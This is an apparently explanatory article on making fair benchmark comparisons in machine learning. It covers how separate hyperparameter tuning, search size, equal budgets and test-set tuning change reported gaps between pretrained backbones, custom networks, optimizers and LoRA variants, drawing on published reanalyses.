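Using one training recipe for pretrained networks and another for networks trained from scratch isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because pretrained networks don't all work best with the same settings. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-101 on seven image datasets for 300 epochs, varying the learning rate, weight decay and momentum.

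Momentum carries a fraction m of each step over into the next. If the gradient stays the same, the step grows toward 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), times its original size. A learning rate of η therefore has an effective value of η/(1 − m), and reducing momentum from the usual 0.9 to zero cuts that value tenfold. This change alone lowered the error on photographs of dog breeds from 17.2% to 11.0% but raised it on photographs of aircraft from 17.6% to 20.6%.

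The best effective learning rate was 0.001 for the dog dataset and 1.0 for the aircraft dataset. The best rate was generally lower for datasets that resembled ImageNet, as one would expect if the pretrained weights were already close to a good solution. When Li and colleagues trained from scratch, the best rate was much higher and nearly the same for every dataset.

The best data augmentation also depended on the other settings. With the default settings, cropping the training pictures at random sizes and proportions instead of a fixed size raised the error on dogs from 12.0% to 17.2% but lowered it on aircraft from 21.7% to 17.6%. Without momentum, the two cropping methods gave about the same error on dogs.

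The researchers also measured how many percentage points lower the error was with fine-tuning than with training from scratch, before and after tuning the training settings for each. Before tuning, each method already used its own customary learning rate, 0.01 for fine-tuning and 0.1 for training from scratch.

| Dataset | Lead of fine-tuning, default settings | Lead of fine-tuning, both tuned |
|---|---|---|
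| Cars | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Birds | 25.6 | 13.7 |
| Flowers | 19.8 | 13.6 |
| Dogs | 21.1 | 19.5 |

On cars and aircraft, most of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from the training settings. On dogs, nearly all of it remained after tuning, but the dog dataset was built from ImageNet pictures, so the pretrained network may have been trained on some of the test photographs. The accuracies after tuning are somewhat too high for both kinds of network, because the researchers seem to have chosen settings using the same pictures on which they report accuracy. They also tried only six combinations of settings for training from scratch, fewer than for fine-tuning, so the remaining gaps may be slightly too large.

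### Recent evidence from optimizers and LoRA

Studies of language models have since tested the same problem on a larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined optimizers whose inventors said they would train a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Changing the optimizer doesn't change the architecture or the data, so any unfairness must come from the settings.

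Researchers trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights using eleven optimizers. For each optimizer, they tuned the smaller models by varying one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that helped, until nothing improved. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were about 1.1 times as fast.

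Many of the larger claimed speedups over AdamW came from a weak baseline. Several papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer didn't make the comparison fair either, because different optimizers work best with different settings. AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a fairly similar optimizer, did best with about 0.6. The best new optimizers still had a real advantage, training models under 520 million weights about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Soap, one of these optimizers, had originally been compared with a separately tuned AdamW, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

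LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model with fewer resources by freezing each pretrained weight matrix W and training only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants that they say work better. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

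They then compared LoRA with nine variants, searching a wide range of learning rates for each. On mathematics problems with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other, but the learning rates that produced them differed widely. PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the largest components of W, needed a rate about a tenth of LoRA's. The 1/λ rule above predicts this, because the error curved about ten times as sharply at PiSSA's starting point as at LoRA's.

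The choice of shared learning rate can therefore determine which method scores higher. With another small model, Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA beat LoRA by 3 points at a learning rate of 0.0002, and LoRA beat PiSSA by 4 points at 0.0011. The two methods scored 20.7% and 20.5% at their own best rates, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

Two other papers agree. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, tested 20 variants in over 3,000 experiments, some of them on image classification. At a very low learning rate, one variant beat LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics problems. When every method used its best rate, the top variant led LoRA by 0.08 points. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that PiSSA beats another variant, MiLoRA, with large batches and loses to it with small ones. The original LoRA beats both on mathematics at its own best batch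 size. These batch size effects may be partly due to the learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that larger batches need higher rates, and that batch size made little difference once they tuned the rate.

Most LoRA variants don't clearly beat the original after tuning, at least on models with up to 13 billion weights. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One as a possible exception. They didn't test it, but its inventors reported a lead of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates.

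### What counts as an equal budget

Researchers who abandon identical settings can still try to give each network an equal budget, but there are several ways to define that budget.

Training every network for the same number of epochs shows which is ahead after that many passes through the data. This is useful to someone who plans to train for exactly that long. As the invented curves show, it gives little indication of what a slower-learning network could reach with more training.

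Under equal compute, each network trains for the same number of hours on the same hardware, so a small, fast network gets more epochs. If the custom network in the invented example took a fifth as long per epoch, it could train for 50 epochs while the pretrained one trained for 10. It would then score 86.2% against the pretrained network's 89.5%, and the gap would fall from 47 points to 3. This comparison is useful to someone with limited hardware and time.

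Someone who downloads pretrained weights can ignore the training that produced them, but a researcher who wants to know whether pretraining is an efficient way to learn has to count it. He, Girshick and Dollár do this for the COCO detectors. Training from scratch for 540,000 steps takes about 72 epochs, or 8.5 million images. Fine-tuning a pretrained detector for 180,000 steps uses about 3 million COCO images, on top of 128 million ImageNet images in pretraining. COCO images are much larger, though, so the two totals are nearly the same when counted in pixels. By that measure, the scratch run is about the right length for a fair comparison, even though it has three times as many steps as the fine-tuning run.

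Trying the same number of settings for each network shows which one does best for the same tuning effort, but only if the settings cover a suitable range for each. Ten learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 might include the best one for a pretrained backbone but all be too low for a network that starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues note that many LoRA papers that include some tuning report only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search reached the best settings for each method.

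Training each network until it stops improving comes closest to showing how good it can get, provided its other settings also suit it. But it is hard to tell when a network has stopped improving. Most recipes lower the learning rate in stages, and the accuracy of the COCO detectors jumped at each drop, so a network whose accuracy has leveled off can still improve when the rate next drops. Wen and colleagues found that the curves of different optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate was falling, and they recommend comparing only the final results of complete runs. Final accuracy also doesn't show how long the training took, so a reader who has to pay for it needs to see the hours as well.

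### The case for shared settings

Shared settings take less computing time than tuning each model separately. The experiments by Li and colleagues took more than 10,000 hours of graphics-card time, which a small research group can't match for every network in a table. A reader can also check one training recipe more easily than six.

The best argument for shared training settings is that they limit how much authors can favour their own model. In the results on cars, a tuned network trained from scratch had an error of 8.4%, better than the 9.1% of a pretrained network with default settings, but the pretrained network was still ahead when both were tuned. An author who tuned only the scratch network could therefore report a win for it. A shared recipe prevents this, but the author still chooses the recipe, and as PiSSA and LoRA show, that choice can be enough to decide the result. An author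 may also have designed the custom network while training it with that recipe, in which case the recipe already suits it.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and deliberately kept the training settings (hyperparameters) fixed. Few of the changes helped. The researchers argue that a useful change should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", and that if the fixed settings were the problem, at least a few more changes would have happened to work well with them.

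They also tested this on one of the changes, the Universal Transformer, which had a loss of 2.40 where the ordinary transformer had 2.18 (lower is better). Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat the original 2.40, and the best reached 2.27. Tuning therefore closed more than half the gap but didn't change the ranking. This somewhat supports using fixed settings, but it is only one case, and they had already switched to a different optimizer for two other changes that did badly with the shared one.

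Their argument works best for small changes to one architecture, when every network starts from random weights. It works less well for comparing custom networks with pretrained ones, because good settings for training from random weights differ so much from good settings for fine-tuning. Shared settings can still give useful evidence if the reader knows which network they were meant for. He, Girshick and Dollár used settings optimized for pretrained detectors, so the settings are unlikely to explain why the detector trained from scratch matched the pretrained one. If it had done worse, the settings could have been the reason. Similarly, a custom network's win over a pretrained backbone is stronger evidence when both use the settings recommended for the backbone than when both use the custom network's settings.

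*A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Abou Baker, Zengeler and Handmann, 2026; first published in 2022) fine-tuned eleven networks on five datasets and ranked them by accuracy divided by number of weights. The order was the same after one epoch as after ten, but this is weak evidence that training length hardly matters, because the ranking depends mostly on size. SqueezeNet, which came first, has about a fiftieth as many weights as AlexNet, which came tenth. If AlexNet scored 90%, SqueezeNet would rank higher with an accuracy of only 2%.

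All eleven networks were also pretrained, so none had to learn basic features from scratch, and Abou Baker and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each. Their result therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the accuracy ranking, and it doesn't show whether a custom network starting from random weights can compete after one epoch or ten.

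## How much can an undisclosed hyperparameter search add?

A researcher who trains a custom network ten times with different settings and reports the best result will usually report a higher score than one who trains it once, even if all ten settings are equally good. If each pretrained backbone in the same table had only one run, part of the gap comes from the nine extra runs. Papers rarely give the number of runs, so readers can't subtract this effect, but they can estimate how large it might be.

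### Why the best of several trials scores higher

Think of each trial's score as a random draw from one distribution. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the score to expect from the best of n trials:

E[V*ₙ] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Here V is the score of one trial, V*ₙ is the best score among n trials, and the sum runs over every possible score v. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ when the trials are independent. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v gives the probability that the best score is exactly v.

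Researchers can estimate these probabilities from trials they have already run. Suppose five trials scored 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88%, for an average of 84%. With n = 2, the formula gives these scores weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 85.6%. Trying two settings and keeping the better one would therefore add about 1.6 points over trying one.

That estimate is slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, so some of its pairs are a single trial counted twice. Averaging the better score over the ten pairs of different trials gives 86.0%. Dodge and colleagues used one letter for both the number of scores observed (five here) and the size of the imagined search (two). *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S,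 Mai and colleagues, 2019) restates the formula with separate letters.

For normally distributed scores, the expected lead of the best trial depends only on n and the standard deviation, which is 2 points in the next table. The last column gives the chance that the best trial beats a single run of an equally good network. This chance is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to score highest.

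| Trials | Average lead over a single trial | Chance of beating one run of an equally good network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 75% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 91% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 98% |

The lead grows slowly with the number of trials but in direct proportion to the spread. When only the random seed varies, the spread is often small. The standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.69 points in the 50-run experiments described earlier would give the best of ten seeds a lead of 0.2 to 1.1 points. Changing the learning rate or dropout can spread scores much more widely. The three settings that Avro and colleagues tried moved their custom network's score on the rice dataset by 5 points.

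Later trials add less than the table suggests because real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly. Some settings fail badly, while the good ones cluster near the best accuracy the network can reach. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) ran up to 100 trials per optimizer and noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have given similar results. But they had already narrowed their search ranges, and a wider search could take more trials to level off.

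### Better settings and better luck

A winning trial may have better settings, in which case networks trained with those settings will also do better on new pictures. It may also have been lucky, for example because the held-out pictures happened to suit it, and that part of its advantage disappears on new pictures.

Suppose each score is the sum of the settings' true quality and some luck, both normally distributed and independent. The winner's expected lead then splits in proportion to their variances. If quality has a standard deviation of 1.6 points and luck one of 1.2, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 points, as in the table. Quality accounts for 2.56/4, or 64%, of the variance, so about 2.0 points of the best of ten trials' expected 3.1-point lead come from better settings and 1.1 from luck. This excludes luck that all trials share, such as an easy set of held-out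 pictures, because it raises every score equally and doesn't change which trial wins.

Researchers can remove the luck by choosing the winner on a validation set and then scoring it once on separate test pictures. In the example, the reported score would then be 2.0 points above that of an average trial. A user of the network would get that gain too. But if the baseline had only one trial, the gain doesn't show that the custom design is better, since a similar search might have improved the baseline as much.

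Luck in training is a partial exception. A lucky random seed can produce a network that really is more accurate on new pictures. Anyone who downloads the trained weights gets that improvement, but it doesn't carry over when the same design is trained again with another seed.

A long search can also fit the validation set too closely. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studies this problem by reanalysing other researchers' published data from tuning runs.

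### Searches that papers don't count

Authors can run many trials without thinking of them as a search. Someone who designs a custom network might train it, see a disappointing score, add a layer and train it again. Each version is a trial, even if the paper describes only the last one. This kind of search usually helps only the custom network.

Choosing the best epoch, as Avro and colleagues did, is also a search. Fifty epochs don't amount to fifty independent trials, though, because a network changes little from one epoch to the next. Authors may also repeat a run with several random seeds and keep the best, or adjust only one network's settings for each dataset, as Khan and colleagues did with their custom network's learning rate.

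Trying these choices in combination multiplies the number of trials. Four arrangements of layers, three learning rates and five seeds make 60 trials, though the paper might list one architecture and one learning rate.

Dodge and colleagues estimated how large an unreported search might have been. They ran their own random searches on published models and calculated how many trials it would take for the expected best score to match the published one. One example came from the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reported that its own model, DGEM, outperformed three others. Matching DGEM's published score took about 20 trials, while matching the simplest baseline's took 2. With more trials, all four models did substantially better than their published scores.

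For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. Dodge and colleagues suspect that its developers used both intuition and extensive tuning but reported neither. These estimates depend on the ranges searched, so they don't show how many trials the original authors ran. A skilled person might find good settings in far fewer.

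The standard networks have also benefited from searches that don't appear in the table. Researchers have been refining training recipes for ResNet-50 for years, and anyone who uses one benefits from those trials without running them. Dodge and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure how much past experience has gone into a popular model's usual settings. A custom network with ten reported trials might therefore have had less tuning than a backbone with one. How much this helps the backbone depends on how well the old settings suit the new images.

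### When the search decides the ranking

If two models gain different amounts from each extra trial, the winner can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues showed this by classifying film reviews into five categories, from very negative to very positive. They ran 50 random trials each for a convolutional network and for logistic regression, a much simpler method that weights words and short phrases. The best validation scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression. But logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials.

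Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal between frozen features and fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had concluded that freezing ELMo, a pretrained language network, worked better than fine-tuning it. They got the same result with a search of between about 6 hours and a day. With 10 days, fine-tuning did better, and with less than 2 hours, a simpler set of pretrained word vectors beat both. A table from any one of these searches would not have shown that the ranking depended on search time.

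A win is stronger evidence that a model is better when that model had the smaller hyperparameter search, because giving it more trials won't reverse the result. When the model with the larger search wins, the extra trials may be the reason. A custom network's win after a single run is therefore more convincing than a win after an automated search against untuned backbones.

The range of settings can matter even more than the number of trials. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, gave worse test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simpler method from which it developed. They had tuned the learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. One of those settings is ε, a small number that prevents division by zero. Leaving out some minor corrections, Adam changes each weight by

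α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. With the default ε of 0.00000001, Adam takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight. The step is then about (α/ε) × m, which is SGD with momentum. A search that includes large values of ε, with learning rates to match, should therefore find settings at which Adam does at least as well as momentum.

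Choi and colleagues tested this by repeating one of Wilson's experiments, which trains VGG to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With the original search, Adam again had a higher test error. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers had almost the same error. They then tuned optimizers on several other tasks, and no optimizer did worse than a special case of itself, within the error bars. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across tasks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best result used an ε of 9,475 and reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier result with similar image processing.

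Prabhu Teja S and colleagues object that Choi and colleagues chose the search ranges separately for each task, which takes knowledge that many users don't have. They instead gave each optimizer one distribution of settings for all nine tasks and compared the results after different numbers of random trials. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result, however many trials were run. Tuning all of Adam's settings did worse at first and caught up as the number of trials grew. On the classification tasks, tuning fewer settings gave the better average result up to about 16 trials. These findings don't contradict Choi's, because an optimizer can have excellent settings that a short search is unlikely to find.

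Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) also repeated the VGG experiment in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* and got opposite conclusions from two search ranges. They stress that statistical significance doesn't prevent this. A significance test can show that a difference is larger than the random variation between runs, but only for the search range used. Running each search with more seeds would just have made both conclusions look more certain.

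Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which assumes an adversary who can choose the search ranges and seeds, discard unwanted results, and use up to a fixed amount of computing time. A procedure is safe if that adversary can't lead us to conclude both "SGD beats Adam" and "SGD does not beat Adam". One way to meet the standard is to run a large random search, split its trials into groups, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this works with enough groups, as long as the allowed search distributions don't differ too much. The required number of groups grows with the square root of the adversary's computing time.

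In practice they used a looser version, with 200 trials per optimizer and 10,000 rounds of resampling. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of the rounds. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD is no better, while one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The method protects against contradictory conclusions but can't guarantee that a conclusion is true. Cooper repeats the argument in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) and adds that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, since an unlucky choice of search range gives the same misleading answer every time.

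These optimizer experiments are several years old, but Wen and colleagues' 2025 comparison of separately tuned optimizers supports their main lesson. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) compares tuning methods limited to five trials each. It is hard to explore the learning rate and a wide range of regularization settings together in five trials, so the paper tests whether a fixed list of five good settings could do better than such a search.

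### Choosing settings on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters on the test set, but authors without a separate validation set may do it anyway. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measures how much difference this makes.

The researchers used two image benchmarks and three language tasks. MNIST-1D contains simplified digits represented as one-dimensional signals, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten categories. The language tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The researchers compared eight networks on each benchmark. They trained the image networks from random weights and fine-tuned all the weights of the pretrained language networks.

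Each network had 30 runs, each with a new split of the data and 30 randomly chosen settings. That makes 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in total. In each run, the model with the highest validation accuracy was compared with the model with the highest test accuracy. The difference in their test accuracy is the inflation from choosing on the test set. It is zero when the same model has the highest accuracy on both sets, as happened in nearly half the runs on CIFAR-10.

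The table below shows the inflation in percentage points. The last two columns show how many of the eight networks overtook a higher-ranked one, first when only the overtaking network was tuned on the test set and then when all eight were.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Range across networks | Overtook a rival, one tuned on test | Overtook a rival, all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
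| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |

The inflation was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest, as luck would predict. All of it should be luck, because the validation and test sets were the same size and were drawn at random from the same pool, so choosing on either should give equally good models on average. Fregonara and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new photographs from a later replication of the dataset. Models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% on them, and models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. The check isn't very sensitive, because the original inflation was only 0.12 points, but the result fits this explanation.

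Each of the 40 networks was tuned on the test set in turn, while its rivals were tuned on validation sets, and 18 overtook a rival. BERT-base ranked fifth on RTE with 67.85% when every network was tuned on validation data. Tuning it on the test set raised its score to 69.60% and moved it to third place against the same rivals. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

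When every network was tuned on the test set, only 2 of the 40 overtook another, and the top network stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The inflation was similar for all the networks, so most of it cancelled out when they were compared. Some remained on RTE, where the weakest network gained 2.81 points and the strongest 1.26, narrowing the gap between them from 14.6 points to 13.0. The ranking mostly held because the gaps between most networks were larger than the differences in their inflation. In both exceptions, the two networks were 0.3 points apart or less, far below the usual variation between runs.

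Fregonara and colleagues describe the inflation as small because, for 35 of the 40 networks, it was below the standard deviation between runs. That comparison understates the problem because the inflation always raises the score. Averaging over many runs therefore doesn't remove it, though it does reduce the variation between runs, which can raise or lower a score.

Their results are mildly reassuring about tables in which every network had the same search on the same test pictures, but less so about tables in which researchers tuned a custom network on the test pictures and ran each backbone once. In the experiments, even the disadvantaged networks had 30 trials and missed only the lucky gain from choosing on the test set. A backbone run once also misses the gain from better settings, so the tuned network's total advantage could be considerably larger than the inflation in the table.

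The inflation could also be larger in small applied studies, where test sets often have fewer than 500 images and researchers usually adjust settings by hand after seeing earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search and say that methods that learn from earlier trials might overfit more. They also did not compare networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones on the same benchmark, where the inflation might differ more between the two.

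### How often papers report their searches

Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 14% described the search method, 10% gave the number of trials, and 8% gave the ranges searched. Readers of most of these papers could therefore copy the reported settings but couldn't tell how many trials it took to find them.

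Counting what papers disclose can't show what their authors did. For their *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) therefore asked authors at two other leading conferences how they set hyperparameters, how many baselines they compared and how they used random seeds.

Disclosure still seems patchy in more recent papers, judging by the LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues checked and the seven Dhaka papers. Neither group is a random sample of current research, so we can't tell from them whether reporting has improved overall since 2018.

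Checklists now ask for more detail. The checklist accompanying *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* asks whether all methods got the same resources and whether the search spaces and tuning were specified. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, asks for detailed descriptions of all the models trained, which would include the versions of a custom network that its designers discarded. Dodge and colleagues' checklist asks for the ranges searched as well as the number of trials. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond disclosure and recommends tuning baselines as thoroughly as the new method, for instance with identical tuning budgets.

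## What happens to reported gaps in image recognition when the baselines are tuned again?

Researchers can find out how much of a published gap came from a weak baseline by retraining it with better settings. Several groups have done this in image recognition, usually for many papers at once. Some gaps vanished or reversed, others shrank, and a few survived.

### Small datasets

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods for learning from a few dozen pictures per category without pretraining, conditions close to those of a typical custom-network paper. Some of the methods change the network's layers, and others change the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. The usual baseline is an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss function.

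The researchers used six datasets, each with 500 to 50,000 training images and 30 to 80 per category. Two show everyday objects, and the others show birds, satellite views, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. Every method used the same standard architectures, a Wide ResNet for the smallest images and ResNet-50 for the rest, and started from random weights.

Every method, including the baseline, had its own search of 100 or 250 trials on each dataset. The search covered the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method, and it stopped unpromising trials early. About 40% of the training images were used for validation. The researchers then trained each method ten times with its best settings and scored it on separate test images.

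The tuned baseline averaged 67.9%, higher than all eight methods except Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns and averaged 68.7%. The next best of the eight averaged 64.9%.

Three of the original papers used the same baseline architecture as Brigato and colleagues and similar data, so their baseline scores can be compared with the tuned ones. On CIFAR-10 with 50 pictures per category, two of them reported 46.5% and 52.2%, and the tuned baseline reached 58.2%. On ImageNet with 50 pictures per category, the third reported 26.4%, and the tuned baseline reached 45.0%. The baseline scores rose by about 12, 6 and 19 points, while the papers' new methods changed much less when Brigato and colleagues tuned them. Two scored up to 2 points below their published results, and one scored about 5 points above. The original researchers had apparently chosen good settings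 for their own methods and left the baseline with defaults.

The default training settings come from work on large datasets. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, a common default (a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001) gave about 46% accuracy, while the best combination in a grid search gave about 58%. Small datasets seem to need much stronger weight decay, so tuning only the learning rate isn't enough.

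### What changed when the auditors repeated their search

A year later, the same four researchers extended the work in *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022), which tested ten methods on five of the datasets, leaving out ImageNet. They ran three tuning searches per method and dataset, using different selections of training images where possible, and averaged 30 final runs. The baseline scored 57.7% with default settings and 70.2% after tuning. All ten methods beat the untuned baseline on average, but only Harmonic Networks clearly beat the tuned one.

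For four methods, the published lead over the baseline can be compared with the lead after the method and the baseline were both tuned. Leads are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the baseline was ahead.

| Method | Pictures | Published lead | Lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | Everyday objects | 8.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmonic Networks | Everyday objects | 6.2 | 2.8 |
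| Auxiliary Learning | Birds | 7.3 | −9.8 |
| Cosine loss | Birds | 15.7 | −3.9 |

Three of the four leads reversed, and the lead of Harmonic Networks shrank by about half.

The repeated searches also changed the auditors' earlier results. On the five datasets that both papers share, Harmonic Networks led the baseline by an average of 0.7 points in 2021 and 3.8 in 2022. Five other methods came within 1.6 points of the baseline in 2022, whereas no other method had come within 3 in 2021. The single search in 2021 had probably favored the baseline by chance.

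An auditor might also tune the old method more thoroughly than the new ones. Brigato and colleagues gave every method the same number of trials, but they chose that number and the training length in preliminary experiments with the baseline. Methods with extra settings also had more combinations to cover in the same number of trials. For the cosine loss on everyday objects, a grid search on the test pictures found settings about 5 points better than those from the validation search. The baseline gained about 3 points from its own grid search, so better searching might make the two methods nearly equal in accuracy on that dataset. Deliberate bias seems unlikely, because two of the four auditors, Barz and Denzler, had invented the cosine loss.

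Re-implementing someone else's method can also fail. One method's loss functions were described too ambiguously to reproduce, so the auditors tested only its architecture, and its low score is weak evidence about the full method. Where they could, they checked their versions against published scores, and all four methods in the table came within a point of the original result or exceeded it.

Brigato and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on three of the datasets, with the same search procedure. The table gives accuracies in percent.

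| Pictures | ResNet-50, from scratch | Harmonic Networks, from scratch | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 64.5 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| Satellite views | 90.6 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Medieval handwriting | 70.2 | 77.3 | 75.2 |

On the handwritten manuscripts, Harmonic Networks, which use specially designed layers, beat a pretrained ResNet-50 by 2 points after the researchers had tuned both. They attribute this to the difference between manuscripts and the photographs in ImageNet. But pretraining still improved ResNet-50 by 5 points on the manuscripts. Harmonic Networks did better because their layers improved it by 7 points.

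### Baselines copied from paper to paper

Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, for uses such as image search and face recognition. One of its oldest loss functions, the contrastive loss of 2006, pulls pictures of the same category together and pushes others apart. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many later papers reported scores more than twice those of the contrastive loss.

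"A Metric Learning Reality Check" traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs as there were pictures in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The code also set the margin of the triplet loss, an older method, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later researchers cited the low scores instead of training the baselines themselves.

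Other differences favoured the newer methods too. A widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet-50, while the competing methods used GoogleNet, an older network. Even before any training on the new task, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on bird pictures and GoogleNet 41.1%. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the best test score seen during training.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods using the same ImageNet-pretrained network. They tried 50 settings for each method's loss function, scored each setting by four-fold cross-validation within the training categories, and averaged ten final runs. The scores below are the percentages of test pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same category.

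| Pictures | Pretrained network, no further training | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

When the baselines were tuned again, the reported gap disappeared on images of birds and shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points on images of cars and products. Choosing the best of twelve newer methods for the comparison also makes the newer methods look slightly better than they are.

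The auditors did not tune the network's learning rate or the batch size, which they set at 32 pictures for every method. This put at least one method at a disadvantage. FastAP, a loss from 2019, was among the weakest, but it matched the others on bird images when they increased the batch size to 256.

### Recipes that the original authors did not have

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many later papers compared their architectures with scores from its early training recipes. Wightman and colleagues kept the architecture unchanged and looked for a better recipe. The widely used PyTorch version, trained for 90 epochs, reaches 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With 600 epochs, stronger data augmentation and a different optimizer and loss function, ResNet-50 reached 80.4%. A 100-epoch recipe that needed less compute reached 78.1%.

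They then trained other architectures with the 600-epoch recipe. The next table shows each architecture's lead over ResNet-50 in percentage points, first with the earlier recipes and then with both models trained using the 600-epoch recipe.

| Architecture | Lead with earlier recipes | Lead with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 | 0.3 |
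| RegNetY-4GF | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The first three leads almost disappeared. Repeated runs of ResNet-50 with this recipe had a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so differences of 0.1 or 0.3 points between single runs mean little. The other two leads shrank but remained.

But the new recipe was designed for ResNet-50 and doesn't suit every network. EfficientNet-B4 reached 82.9% with its developers' recipe but only 81.6% with this one. If each network uses the better of the two recipes, EfficientNet-B4 leads ResNet-50 by 2.5 points instead of 1.2, though it also uses larger images.

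ResNeXt and SE-ResNet came out before the newer training recipes existed, so their comparisons may have been fair at the time. But someone choosing a network today can use those recipes, which makes the old gap a poor guide.

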